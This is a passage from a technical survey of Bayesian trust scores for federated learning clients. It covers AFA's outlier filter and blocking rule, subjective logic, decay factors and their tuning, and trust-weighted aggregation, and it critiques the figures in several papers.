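1. It averages the clients' parameters, weighting client $k$ by $n_k r_k$, its number of examples times its trust score.
2. It computes the cosine similarity $s_k$ between each client's parameters and this average.
3. It finds the mean, the median $m$ and the standard deviation σ of the similarities. If the mean is below the median, it rejects every client with $s_k < m - \xi\sigma$. Otherwise, it rejects every client with $s_k > m + \xi\sigma$.
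4. It repeats the first three steps with the remaining clients until it rejects nobody. The multiplier ξ starts at 2 and rises by 0.5 each time, which limits the number of honest clients rejected.
5. It records a good round for each client it kept and a bad round for each one it rejected, and updates their Beta distributions.

A client can be rejected for being too similar to the average. If a client sends enormous parameters, it dominates the average, so its similarity is close to 1 while the honest clients look like outliers. The median similarity still belongs to an honest client as long as fewer than half the clients are bad.

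For example, suppose seven honest clients have a similarity of 0.9 and three attackers have 0.1. The mean is 0.66, the median is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.37. The mean is below the median, so the server rejects clients below 0.9 − 2 × 0.37, or about 0.17, which removes all three attackers.

The starting multiplier of 2 works well when clients split cleanly into two groups. If a fraction $q$ of clients share one similarity and the rest share another, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ times the difference between the two values. Two standard deviations are smaller than that difference whenever $q$ is below one half, so the server catches the smaller group. In the second pass, the multiplier is 2.5, and the server catches a separate group only if it makes up less than 20% of the remaining clients. Detection is harder in practice because similarities also vary among honest clients.

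Trust scores affect the detector as well as the final model, because they weight the average that the detector uses as its reference. A trusted client pulls this reference towards its own parameters, so the detector is less likely to reject that client for low similarity.

Muñoz-González and colleagues call their model of client quality a hidden Markov model, but their equations have no rule for how the hidden quantity θ changes between rounds. Such a model normally includes one, which here would allow θ to rise or fall during training. Instead, each round's posterior becomes the next round's prior unchanged, so the counts only grow and the first round matters as much as the latest. This is the plain Beta update for a constant θ, although Jøsang and Ismail had already included a forgetting factor in 2002.

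### When AFA blocks a client

AFA permanently blocks a client when the posterior probability that θ is at most 0.5 exceeds a threshold, which Muñoz-González and colleagues set at 0.95. The decision depends on the amount of evidence as well as the score. Clients with posteriors of Beta(4, 6) and Beta(40, 60) both have a score of 0.4, but the probability that θ is at most 0.5 is 0.75 for the first and 0.98 for the second, so AFA would block only the second.

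In the experiments, every client started with a Beta(3, 3) prior. The table applies the stated rule to a client that fails every round. Its figures do not appear in the paper.

| Bad rounds | Posterior | Score | Probability that θ ≤ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(3, 3) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | Beta(3, 4) | 0.429 | 0.656 |
| 2 | Beta(3, 5) | 0.375 | 0.773 |
| 3 | Beta(3, 6) | 0.333 | 0.855 |
| 4 | Beta(3, 7) | 0.300 | 0.910 |
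| 5 | Beta(3, 8) | 0.273 | 0.945 |
| 6 | Beta(3, 9) | 0.250 | 0.967 |

With a strict threshold of 0.95, blocking a client therefore takes six bad rounds, but Muñoz-González and colleagues give the minimum as five and report that many clients were blocked after exactly five. Either numbering the rounds from zero or rounding 0.945 up to 0.95 would explain the difference. The paper also gives the threshold as 0.5 in one place, but that value would block a client after its first bad round.

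The prior affects how quickly a client is blocked, even if the starting score stays the same. By the same calculation, a client that fails every round is blocked after four rounds with a Beta(1, 1) prior and after nine with Beta(10, 10). Any good rounds already on the client's record delay blocking further.

Under the rule with a Beta(3, 3) prior, the server has about a 2% chance of ever blocking the honest hospital that the detector flags in 40% of rounds, compared with 17% under a simple cut-off at one half after ten rounds. But the server is equally unlikely to block an attacker with the same pass rate.

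### What the 2019 experiments found

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested AFA on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Spambase, a set of e-mails labelled as spam or not. They used either 10 or 100 clients and made 30% of them bad in three different ways. Some clients added large random noise to the model's parameters, some trained with every label set to zero, and some trained on noisy inputs. The error rates for MNIST with 10 clients, in per cent, were:

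| Method | No bad clients | Random parameters | Label flipping | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFA | 2.80 | 2.99 | 2.96 | 3.04 |
| Plain average | 2.56 | 90.03 | 8.48 | 3.79 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.96 | 4.01 | 78.98 | 3.94 |
| Median | 2.82 | 3.17 | 11.55 | 3.56 |

AFA's error barely changed under any of the attacks. Its large lead over Multi-Krum under label flipping is not very typical. Multi-Krum's error of 78.98% had a standard deviation of 23 points over ten random splits of the data, and with 100 clients its error was only 4.62%, compared with AFA's 3.98%. AFA still did significantly better than Multi-Krum in 25 of the 32 combinations of dataset, client number and scenario, and worse in one. It did significantly better than the median in 20 and worse in two.

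AFA blocked every bad client on MNIST, FashionMNIST and Spambase. On CIFAR-10 it blocked only 20% of the noisy clients when there were 10 clients in total and 2.7% when there were 100. The noisy clients it missed did little harm. With 10 clients, AFA's error was 31.61% when some were noisy and 31.94% when none were, and plain averaging did equally well. The noisy clients' updates were probably close enough to the honest ones to pass the similarity test in most rounds.

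Blocking also reduces communication. If the server removes three of ten clients after five rounds of a 100-round run, it avoids 28.5% of all exchanges, the same saving that Muñoz-González and colleagues report. With 100 clients, AFA's aggregation step took 0.35 seconds per round, compared with 4.51 for Multi-Krum, 3.68 for the median and 0.03 for the plain average.

These experiments provide little evidence about the value of the Beta score itself. AFA rejects suspicious updates in every round before it uses the score to weight the rest, and the experiments did not test the same filter without the score. They also used the easiest setting for judging clients by their past rounds, because clients held random, equal shares of the data, which made honest updates similar, and bad clients misbehaved from the first round.

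### Scores for graded outcomes

The Beta update also works with grades between 0 and 1. Jøsang and Ismail let each outcome add to both counts, so a grade of 0.8 adds 0.8 to the good count and 0.2 to the bad one. The server can multiply both amounts by a weight if some rounds matter more.

This loses some information, though. Ten grades of 0.5 add five to each count, and so do five grades of 0 and five of 1. A client that sends mediocre updates gets the same posterior as one that alternates between excellent and harmful ones.

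The Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes, keeps the difference. The server divides grades into levels and stores a count $R_i$ for each level $i$. If $c_i$ is the base rate of that level and $W$ is the weight of the prior, the estimated probability that the next update falls in level $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{R_i + W c_i}{W + \sum_j R_j}$$

With two levels, $W = 2$ and base rates of one half, this is the Beta update from a Beta(1, 1) prior.

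Jøsang and Haller give an example with five levels, $W = 2$ and a base rate of 0.2 for each level. Ten ratings at the middle level give it a probability of 10.4/12, or 0.87, and every other level 0.03. Five ratings at the bottom level and five at the top give those two levels 0.45 each. Both records have an average score of 0.5, but if the bottom level means a harmful update, the chance that the next update is harmful is 3% for the first client and 45% for the second.

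When there are many levels, a uniform prior makes the score slow to respond to evidence. A uniform Dirichlet distribution over 100 levels requires $W = 100$. If a client then lands in the same level 100 times in a row, the formula gives that level a probability of only about one half. Jøsang and Haller recommend keeping $W = 2$, which gives 0.98. The Dirichlet update also ignores the order of the levels, so a run of "good" updates does not make an "excellent" one any more likely than a "bad" one.

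### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, a system for reasoning with uncertain probabilities, expresses the same record as three numbers that add up to 1. *PaTAS* (2025), a framework for assessing trust in neural networks, uses the standard conversion:

$$\text{belief} = \frac{S}{S+F+W}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{F}{S+F+W}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{W}{S+F+W}$$

With $W = 2$, the client with 1 good round out of 2 has a belief of 0.25, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.5. The client with 100 out of 200 has 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. To get a single score, the server adds the base rate times the uncertainty to the belief:

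$$r = \text{belief} + c \times \text{uncertainty} = \frac{S + Wc}{S+F+W}$$

This equals the Beta mean, so the conversion alone does not improve the estimate. It is useful mainly when evidence comes from others. Suppose a server rates an evaluator's advice at 0.8 for belief, 0.1 for disbelief and 0.1 for uncertainty, and the evaluator rates a client at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Under the rule that Jøsang and Ismail describe, the server multiplies the evaluator's belief and disbelief by 0.8, which gives 0.56 and 0.08, and assigns the remaining 0.36 to uncertainty. Doubts about the evaluator therefore make the server less certain about the client but do not count as evidence against the client.

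Madabushi, Wasif and Cho (2025) use subjective logic in *MURIM*, a scheme for paying clients. The server tests whether a client's speed matches the computing resources it reported and whether its contribution is an outlier, which may mean that the client added the wrong amount of privacy noise. A clear pass sets belief to 1, a borderline result sets uncertainty to 1, and a clear failure sets disbelief to 1. With a base rate of 0.5, these outcomes give scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The server multiplies the two tests' scores to get the client's reliability for the round, which affects its payment.

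*MURIM* uses uncertainty to mark a borderline measurement, so a client with borderline results in every one of a hundred rounds could still count as fully uncertain. In the standard usage, which the conversion above follows, uncertainty means a lack of evidence and shrinks with every round. Madabushi and colleagues state that evidence accumulates over rounds but give no formula for this.

The reliability score was tested with 100 clients, ten of which misreported. When all clients had similar data, the server removed every misreporting client and no honest ones. When their data differed (non-IID data), removing more of the misreporting clients meant also removing more honest ones. The table shows average numbers of clients for MNIST and for ADULT, a dataset for predicting income.

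| Dataset | Minimum reliability | Honest clients removed | Misreporting clients left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 0 | 1.6 |
| MNIST | 0.08 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| MNIST | 0.10 | 3.8 | 0 |
| ADULT | 0.10 | 0 | 1.4 |
| ADULT | 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| ADULT | 0.20 | 5.1 | 0 |
| ADULT | 0.30 | 10.0 | 0 |

These thresholds are very low on a 0-to-1 scale. The smallest non-zero score for a single round is 0.25, so if the long-term score is a simple average, a client below 0.10 must have scored zero in more than 60% of rounds. Some honest clients with unusual data apparently scored zero that often. The score also measures whether clients report truthfully and follow the privacy rules, but a client that does both can still send harmful updates.

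### Rate of good updates and probability of hostility

The Beta posterior describes how often a client's updates pass the detector. Bouchiha and Blanc similarly interpret their reputation score as an estimate of the probability that a robust rule selects the client. The probability that the client is hostile is a different quantity. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes the two by giving each client a private type, benevolent or malicious, and a separate choice between sending an honest or a poisoned update.

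To estimate a client's type, the server has to assume how each type behaves. Suppose the detector flags honest clients at rate $f$, and hostile clients attack in every round, so it flags them at rate $p$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{hostile} \mid S, F)}{P(\text{honest} \mid S, F)} = \frac{P(\text{hostile})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \left(\frac{p}{f}\right)^{F} \left(\frac{1-p}{1-f}\right)^{S}$$

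With $f = 0.1$ and $p = 0.7$, each flag multiplies the odds that a client is hostile by 7, and each clean round divides them by 3. If the prior probability that a client is hostile is 10%, a single flag raises it to 44%.

The two calculations can disagree sharply about the same client. After 50 rounds, the hospital with unusual data should have about 20 flags. Starting from Beta(1, 1), its trust score is 31/52, or 0.60, which describes its record accurately. The formula for types gives a 98% probability that the hospital is hostile. It allows only two kinds of client, one flagged in 10% of rounds and one in 70%, and the hospital's record fits the second slightly better in each round on average. Over many rounds, these small differences add up to near certainty that the hospital is hostile, even though it isn't.

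The opposite error occurs with a client that plans to attack later. After 50 clean rounds its trust score is 0.98, and the formula above makes hostility look practically impossible. But if hostile clients behave exactly like honest ones until they attack, clean rounds are equally likely for both types and the probability of hostility should stay at 10%. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by rating each other and making honest sales.

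*TrustFed* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) estimates client types and assumes that a client which sends a malicious model in the first round remains malicious throughout. The server runs lightweight tests on some of the clients in each round and updates the probabilities that different sets of clients are malicious. When one of these probabilities passes a threshold, the server pauses training and starts a more intensive audit, in which the suspects upload their training parameters so that the auditor can reproduce their work. This would give an honest hospital with unusual data a chance to show that it isn't malicious before it is removed.

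In Palit's method, the server uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each client is malicious. Palit says that trust scores derive from these probabilities, but the formula for the trust score does not include them. It multiplies the previous score by a factor based on how anomalous and how useful the latest update was. In tests on CIFAR-10 with backdoor attacks, the method's average ROC-AUC, which measures how well a score ranks hostile clients above honest ones, was 0.53. Random guessing gives 0.5, so this result is hard to reconcile with Palit's statement that the probabilities for different clients separate early in training.

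## Discounting old evidence and choosing the decay factor

The plain Beta update counts a client's first round as heavily as its latest one. Suppose a hospital passes the detector in 200 rounds and then installs faulty software that spoils every update. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, its trust score is still 0.90 after 21 bad rounds. Discounting old rounds makes the score respond faster when a client's behavior changes, but it leaves the server with less evidence about every client, including those whose behavior never changes.

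### The decay recursion

Let $s$ be 1 after a good round and 0 after a bad one, and let $f = 1 - s$. With a decay factor λ between 0 and 1, the server updates its counts as follows:

$$S \leftarrow \lambda S + s, \qquad F \leftarrow \lambda F + f$$

Jøsang and Ismail built this rule into their reputation system and credit it to Jøsang's earlier work. An outcome from $k$ rounds ago has weight $\lambda^k$, so all outcomes count equally when λ = 1 and only the latest counts when λ = 0. The recursion needs only two numbers per client and gives the same result as storing the whole history and reweighting it every round.

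After $n$ rounds, the total weight of the evidence is $(1-\lambda^n)/(1-\lambda)$, which never exceeds the effective memory, $1/(1-\lambda)$. The half-life of an observation, the number of rounds after which it loses half its weight, is $\ln 0.5/\ln \lambda$.

| λ | Effective memory (observations) | Half-life (rounds) | Highest possible score from Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.917 |
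| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 0.955 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.990 |

Outcomes lose weight gradually rather than being cut off at the end of the effective memory. With λ = 0.95, an outcome from 20 rounds ago still has 36% of its original weight, and in a long record, older outcomes together supply 36% of the evidence.

Jøsang and Ismail simulated a seller who receives 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones. With λ = 0.9, the score (converted to a 0-to-1 scale) climbs to 0.91 after the good ratings and falls below 0.5 at the seventh bad one. Without decay, it would fall below 0.5 at the 26th bad rating, one more than the simulation contains. They also observed that a smaller λ makes the score settle sooner but at a less extreme value; at λ = 0, a seller with only good ratings scores 2/3.

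### What decay does to the Beta distribution

The recursion looks like a bookkeeping trick, but it has a Bayesian reading. Before each new round, the server raises its current posterior to the power λ and multiplies it by the prior raised to the power 1 − λ:

$$\left[\theta^{a+S-1}(1-\theta)^{b+F-1}\right]^{\lambda} \left[\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}\right]^{1-\lambda} = \theta^{a+\lambda S-1}(1-\theta)^{b+\lambda F-1}$$

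Discounting shrinks the observed counts $S$ and $F$ but leaves the prior's parameters $a$ and $b$ unchanged, giving $\mathrm{Beta}(a + \lambda S, b + \lambda F)$. Bayes' rule then adds the new outcome as usual.

Raising a density to a power below 1 flattens it, and the second factor moves it towards the prior. Among all distributions, the product has the smallest weighted sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences (a standard measure of the difference between distributions) from the posterior and the prior, with weights λ and 1 − λ. This allows for the possibility that the client has changed since the last round by moving the server's estimate part of the way back to what it assumed before it had any evidence about the client. The method does not model how clients change, so it is not the exact Bayesian answer for any particular pattern of change.

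Some systems multiply the full Beta parameters by λ, so the prior fades along with the record. Jia and colleagues do this, as did Buchegger and Le Boudec (2004) in *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, a design for file sharing and for mobile devices that relay one another's messages. With λ = 0.95, the two prior counts of 1 shrink to 0.006 each after 100 updates. A client with an unbroken good record then scores almost 1 instead of 0.955. That difference is harmless, but a much larger one appears when a client is absent for a while, as shown below.

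### Decayed counts and moving averages

Many schemes skip the counts and keep a single exponential moving average:

$$r \leftarrow \lambda r + (1-\lambda)s$$

Once the total evidence has reached its ceiling of $1/(1-\lambda)$, the share of good rounds, $S/(S+F)$, follows exactly this rule. The two methods differ before that point. If a new client starts at 0.5 and passes ten rounds in a row with λ = 0.95, the moving average rises to 0.70 and the decayed Beta score with a Beta(1, 1) prior rises to 0.90. The moving average rises more slowly because its arbitrary starting value has the weight of 20 observations, while the Beta prior has the weight of two.

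A moving average also does not track how much evidence supports a score, so it cannot distinguish a new client with a score of 0.5 from a client with a long, mixed record.

In *Fed-Credit* (2024), an early federated example, Chen and colleagues grade each client by the cosine similarity between its model and the new global model, averaged over the layers. The server adds each grade to a moving average called credibility, then subtracts the lowest credibility from every client's. If the moving average has the ordinary form, the subtraction in the first round removes the shared starting value of 1 and leaves 0.1 times the difference between a client's grade and the lowest grade.

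One client therefore always has a credibility of zero, even if everyone is honest. The stored number is relative to the other clients, so it does not show how much evidence the server has or how good the updates are in absolute terms. This probably mattered little in the experiments, because all ten clients took part in every round and so had equally long records. Chen and colleagues list only one setting, a weight of 0.1 on the new grade, so their results do not show how much the method depends on that weight.

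### How forgetting limits certainty

Because the total evidence has a ceiling, so does the server's certainty. Suppose a client fails every round forever. With a Beta(1, 1) prior its posterior approaches Beta(1, 1 + m), where $m = 1/(1-\lambda)$, and

$$P(\theta \le 0.5) = 1 - 0.5^{\,1+m}$$

For this to reach 0.95, $m$ must be at least 3.32, which requires λ of at least about 0.70. With a smaller λ, a server using AFA's blocking threshold would never block any client, because even one that fails every round never gives 95% confidence that θ is at most 0.5. AFA's own Beta(3, 3) prior raises the minimum λ to about 0.81. Values just above the minimum delay blocking. With that prior, a client that always fails crosses the threshold after six rounds if evidence doesn't decay, seven if λ = 0.9 and ten if λ = 0.85.

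In *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) proved that, with a Beta(1, 1) prior, the sum of the two Beta parameters approaches an upper bound of 2 + 1/(1−λ) as the record grows. They compare the certainty at λ = 0.9 to that of eight observations without decay, but their formula gives ten.

Real detectors make mistakes, which lowers certainty further. The table below uses two clients from earlier examples, an attacker that the detector flags in 70% of rounds and an honest hospital that it flags in 40%. The second column shows the confidence that the attacker's θ is at most 0.5 when its counts are at their long-run averages. The third column shows the approximate share of rounds in which the hospital's score falls below 0.5.

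| λ | Confidence about the attacker | Rounds in which the hospital is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 10% |
| 0.99 | above 0.999 | 0.2% |

Without decay, the hospital's score would settle near 0.6 and eventually stop crossing the blocking threshold. Decay keeps the score fluctuating, because a few unlucky rounds can always outweigh the discounted earlier evidence. If the server blocks permanently at the first crossing, it will almost surely block this hospital in a long enough run.

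The Beta distribution is somewhat too wide for a client that never changes. The share of good rounds in a decayed record varies about as much as a plain average over $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ rounds, which is 39 for λ = 0.95, but the distribution's width corresponds to only 20 rounds. The extra width is reasonable if the client may have changed recently, because some of the record may then describe its old behaviour.

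### Counting rounds or participations

The effect of a 13.5-step half-life depends on what counts as a step. On a round clock, the server shrinks every client's counts in every round. On a participation clock, it shrinks a client's counts only when a new outcome arrives for that client. The two clocks are equivalent for hospitals that take part in every round, but they give very different results when the server samples only some of the clients each round.

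If λ = 0.95 and the server samples a client once every 100 rounds, a round clock preserves only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of the client's evidence from one appearance to the next. Its record never exceeds the equivalent of 1.006 observations. On a participation clock, the client keeps 95% of its evidence between appearances, and its record can approach the equivalent of 20 observations. To get the same result for this client from a round clock, the server would need λ = 0.9995.

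Discounting evidence every round, whether or not a client takes part, also favours clients that take part often. With λ = 0.95, a flawless client that takes part in every round has a score of 0.955, while one that takes part in every tenth round has a score of 0.78 just after taking part and 0.71 just before it next does. Weighting the average by these scores would reduce an honest client's influence merely because the server seldom picks it.

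The participation clock has the opposite fault, because it does not discount old evidence while a client is absent. If a hospital returns after 500 rounds with new scanners and a different patient population, its old record still counts in full. Jia and colleagues appear to use this clock, since their update requires an outcome. They limit the problem with a separate rule that lets a machine that leaves keep its score only if it returns within 100 cycles.

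On a round clock, absence also changes the scores of clients with bad records. The next table shows the score of a client that failed every round until its record was full and then stopped participating, again with λ = 0.95. It gives the score both with a prior that stays fixed and with one that decays along with the counts.

| Idle rounds | Score, prior intact | After one good round | Score, prior decayed | After one good round |
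|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

With an intact prior, the bad client's score drifts back toward 0.5, and after 100 rounds the client is almost indistinguishable from a newcomer. It has lost its bad record without changing its identity. A good client's score also drifts toward 0.5, falling from 0.955 to 0.53.

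With a decayed prior, the score stays at zero during the absence because both counts shrink in proportion, but almost no evidence remains to support it. A single good round then raises the score to 0.90. This jump is a strong practical reason to keep the prior separate from the counts.

Buchegger and Le Boudec discount old observations whenever a new one arrives, and they also shrink the counts periodically during inactivity. They wanted devices that everyone had excluded to be able to redeem themselves without being observed. But they shrink the prior as well, so shrinking alone doesn't change an excluded device's score, and the device remains classified as misbehaving until somebody observes it or passes on a report about it.

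The server could avoid that problem by running both clocks and keeping the prior intact. For example, it could apply λ = 0.95 at each participation and 0.999 for each missed round. A client would then keep about 90% of its evidence over 100 missed rounds and 37% over 1,000. The semi-decentralized scheme against label flipping mentioned earlier instead multiplies the score itself by 0.98 in each missed round. Under that rule alone, an honest client with a score of 0.9 would fall to about 0.12 after missing 100 rounds, far below a typical newcomer's score.

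Papers do not always make clear whether evidence decays in every round or only in rounds where the client takes part. *Hire When You Need to* (Tan, 2023) describes a scheme in which a server hires data owners by auction and scores them using decayed outcome counts and a Beta(1, 1) prior that does not decay. An outcome is good if the owner's local model performs at least as well as the previous global model. The formula discounts outcomes by time step, but the text refers to an owner "participating for t time steps", so it is unclear whether steps in which the owner was not hired also count. Tan also writes that a discount factor near 1 puts more emphasis on recent interactions, but in the formula it puts less emphasis on them.

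### Testing decay against clients that change

ElSalamouny and colleagues begin with an example in which a client succeeds five times and the server uses λ = 0.5. The score is 6/7, or 0.86, without decay and 0.75 with decay. When the client then fails once, the undecayed score falls to 0.75 and the decayed score falls to just under 0.5. Whether the larger drop is sensible or excessive depends on how the client really behaves, so they set out to measure the error under an explicit model of behaviour.

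They chose a hidden Markov model, in which the client is always in one of several states, each with its own probability of a good outcome, and moves between them at random with fixed probabilities. The server sees the outcomes but not the state. The error is the average squared difference between the decayed Beta score and the true probability that the next outcome will be good, measured after the process has run for a long time. Their formula requires the process to keep revisiting all its states without following a fixed cycle.

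Their test case has four states, with success probabilities of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. In each round the client stays in its state with probability $\rho$, which they call stability, and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random. For this case the general formula can be simplified. With $c = (4\rho-1)/3$, $V = 0.145$ (the variance of the four probabilities) and $g = (1-\lambda)/(3-2\lambda)$, the error is

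$$\frac{g^2}{1-\lambda^2}\left(0.25 + \frac{2V\lambda c}{1-\lambda c}\right) + c^2V - \frac{2g\,cV}{1-\lambda c}$$

The first term is the variance of the score, the second is the variance of the true probability, and the third reduces the error more the more closely the score tracks that probability. ElSalamouny and colleagues plotted the error as curves, while the table below gives its square root, calculated from the formula, so 0.10 means the score is typically off by about 0.10.

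| Stability ρ | Average stay in a state (rounds) | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | No decay | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

For the unstable client in the first row, decay only makes predictions worse. Its current state is a poor guide to its next one, so the best prediction is its long-run average, which the server estimates best by keeping all the evidence. Decay helps when the client stays in one state long enough for recent rounds to be informative. A client that never changes again needs no decay, and its error goes to zero as λ approaches 1.

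ElSalamouny and colleagues concluded that decay makes sense only when behaviour is relatively stable, and that the result is very sensitive to λ. In the last row, for example, moving from λ = 0.95 to 0.99 increases the typical error by more than half, and dropping decay more than quadruples it. They also showed that the error has no single limit when stability and λ both approach 1, because it depends on how quickly each does so.

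The best memory is much shorter than the average stay in one state. It is about 2.6 observations for a stay of 10 rounds, 8 for 100 and 20 for 1,000, so it grows roughly with the square root of the stay. A longer memory reduces random noise but leaves the score wrong for longer after each change. In this model, a client can change from always good to always bad. If the states were closer together, the best memory would be longer.

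### When an attacker chooses the moment of change

None of these values of λ is optimal against an attacker, because the model assumes that clients switch states at random, regardless of their current score. An attacker can behave well until it is trusted, then switch when its score is high and a wrong estimate does the most damage. The average error over all rounds understates this danger because it combines a few disastrous rounds with hundreds of quiet ones. It also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although trusting a hostile client too much usually does more harm than trusting an honest one too little.

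The long-run view fails for a client that turns hostile once and stays hostile. ElSalamouny and colleagues suggest analysing only the states that such a process eventually enters and never leaves. Here that is the single hostile state, where behaviour is stable and the formula's optimum is therefore no decay. But a server without decay that has seen 200 good rounds needs 200 bad ones to bring the score back to 0.5. This transition doesn't affect the formula because it takes up a vanishing share of an infinite run, but a federated training run may last only a few hundred rounds.

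Another reason to use decay is that it limits how much trust an attacker can build up. Setting λ for this purpose means deciding how much damage is acceptable after a client's behavior changes, and the resulting value may be quite different from the one that best predicts ordinary clients.

### Rules for setting λ

Buchegger and Le Boudec offer a simple rule:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the order of magnitude of the number of observations over which behaviour can reasonably be treated as constant. They derive the rule by supposing that θ is constant. The expected counts then approach $\theta/(1-\lambda)$ and $(1-\theta)/(1-\lambda)$, which are the expected counts from ordinary Bayesian updating after $1/(1-\lambda)$ observations. Setting this number to $m$ gives the rule. An operator who trusts about 20 rounds of history would therefore choose λ = 0.95.

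The rule lets an operator choose λ by estimating $m$, but ElSalamouny and colleagues point out that it comes with no method for doing so. The obvious choice for $m$, the average time between changes, is too large in their four-state model. When that average is 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds, the rule gives λ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, with typical errors of 0.25, 0.28 and 0.29. The best values of λ give errors of 0.19, 0.14 and 0.08.

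Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, remove the parameter by computing the discount from the client's own consistency. Their method was designed for online services, but a server could apply it to blocks of training rounds:

1. The server compares the latest block with the client's earlier record and calculates an accuracy $q$ between 0 and 1. If the latest share of good rounds is $x$ and the earlier record gives a Beta distribution with mean μ and variance $v$, then $q = 1 - \sqrt{(x-\mu)^2 + v}$.
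2. It keeps a second pair of counts, called trust in history. A fraction $q$ of each comparison goes into the good count and the rest into the bad one. Comparisons based on more evidence weigh more.
3. The good share of this second record becomes the weight on the client's old evidence, in place of a fixed λ.

Suppose a client's earlier record has 18 good rounds and 2 bad ones, and the next block has five rounds. If four of the five are good, $q$ is 0.90 and the earlier record keeps its influence. If all five are bad, $q$ is 0.13 and the server discounts the earlier record more heavily. The printed algorithm contradicts the text by adding the two fractions to the opposite counts, and implementers should follow the text.

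The second record has no decay of its own, which weakens the method against a sudden change. It starts with 0.9 good and 0.1 bad. Suppose each comparison adds half a unit of evidence. If the all-bad block follows one ordinary block with $q = 0.90$, the weight on the past falls from 0.90 to 0.71. After 50 ordinary blocks, it falls only to 0.89. The server is therefore slow to discard a long, consistent record after the client's behavior changes. Wang and colleagues assume that agents do not act strategically, so they did not design the method for clients that exploit this weakness.

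They also tried fixed discounts on simulated referrers, which are agents that report on a provider's quality. The referrers' behaviour followed six patterns. Heavy forgetting gave the best predictions for four of them, including one in which the referrer turns bad halfway through. They could not identify a best value for the random and periodic patterns. In each time step, the client made 50 transactions with the provider and could check a report against them. In federated learning, a detector gives the server one outcome per client per round, so heavy forgetting would leave the server with far less evidence.

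### λ = 0.95 in OpenCLAW-Nexus

Jia and colleagues provide the most direct federated example of a decayed Beta score. They use λ = 0.95 and prove that the expected gap between honest and hostile machines after $T$ outcomes is

$$(p_h - p_b)\,\frac{n_T}{n_T + 2\lambda^T}, \qquad n_T = \frac{1-\lambda^T}{1-\lambda}$$

where $p_h$ and $p_b$ are the two groups' probabilities of passing the test. The gap approaches $p_h - p_b$, and λ affects only how fast. The proof assumes that both probabilities stay constant, so it covers machines that misbehave at the same rate from start to finish. It also concerns averages and does not bound how far an individual score may stray. Jia and colleagues describe the result as a guide to intuition and say that an attacker who first builds up a good reputation still needs formal analysis.

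Their experiment does not match the formula well. By the formula, the gap should reach 87% of its final size after ten outcomes, or about 20 rounds if each training machine takes part in half of them, but the reported scores stayed close together for roughly the first 50 rounds. The unreliable machines, which failed 40% of the time, ended below 0.40. If they passed the test in their other rounds as often as honest machines, which ended above 0.85, their scores should have settled at about 0.51 or higher.

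This part of the paper describes the update as an exponential moving average, which could explain the slow start. With λ = 0.95, a moving average closes only 40% of the gap to its final value after ten outcomes. A moving average would not explain the low final scores, however, and it remains unclear whether the reported curves come from the Beta score at all.

Jia and colleagues varied λ in one sensitivity test, which measured the share of successful training rounds when 20% of machines were unreliable. They concluded that 0.95 balances speed of adaptation and stability. But the unreliable machines failed at a constant 40% rate, so there was no change to adapt to, and the analysis by ElSalamouny and colleagues favours no decay in that case. The result favouring 0.95 could be due to chance, since most of Jia and colleagues' results come from single runs. It could also be due to the test that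 updates must pass, because fewer honest updates improve accuracy late in training, so pass rates may drift even when no client changes.

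## Using trust scores to weight, select and block clients

A server can use a client's trust score to scale the client's weight in the average, to decide how often to pick it for training, or to block it when the score falls too low. Each of these uses also affects what evidence the server collects afterwards, so a wrong score can perpetuate itself.

### Weighting the average

If client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples and has a trust score of $r_k$, its weight in the round is

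$$\omega_k = \frac{n_k r_k}{\sum_j n_j r_j}$$

Jia and colleagues weight machines this way in OpenCLAW-Nexus. *A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule against clients that save effort by training too little. The table applies the rule to five clients.

| Client | Examples | Score | Weight by data alone | Weight by data and score | Same, blocking scores below 0.4 |
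|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.9 | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| B | 500 | 0.9 | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| C | 2,000 | 0.8 | 20% | 32% | 50% |
| D | 500 | 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| E | 6,000 | 0.3 | 60% | 36% | 0% |

Client E has the lowest score but still has the largest weight. A client with a score of 0.3 needs only three times as much data to match the weight of one with a score of 0.9. If clients report their own example counts, a distrusted client can offset its low score by overstating $n_k$.

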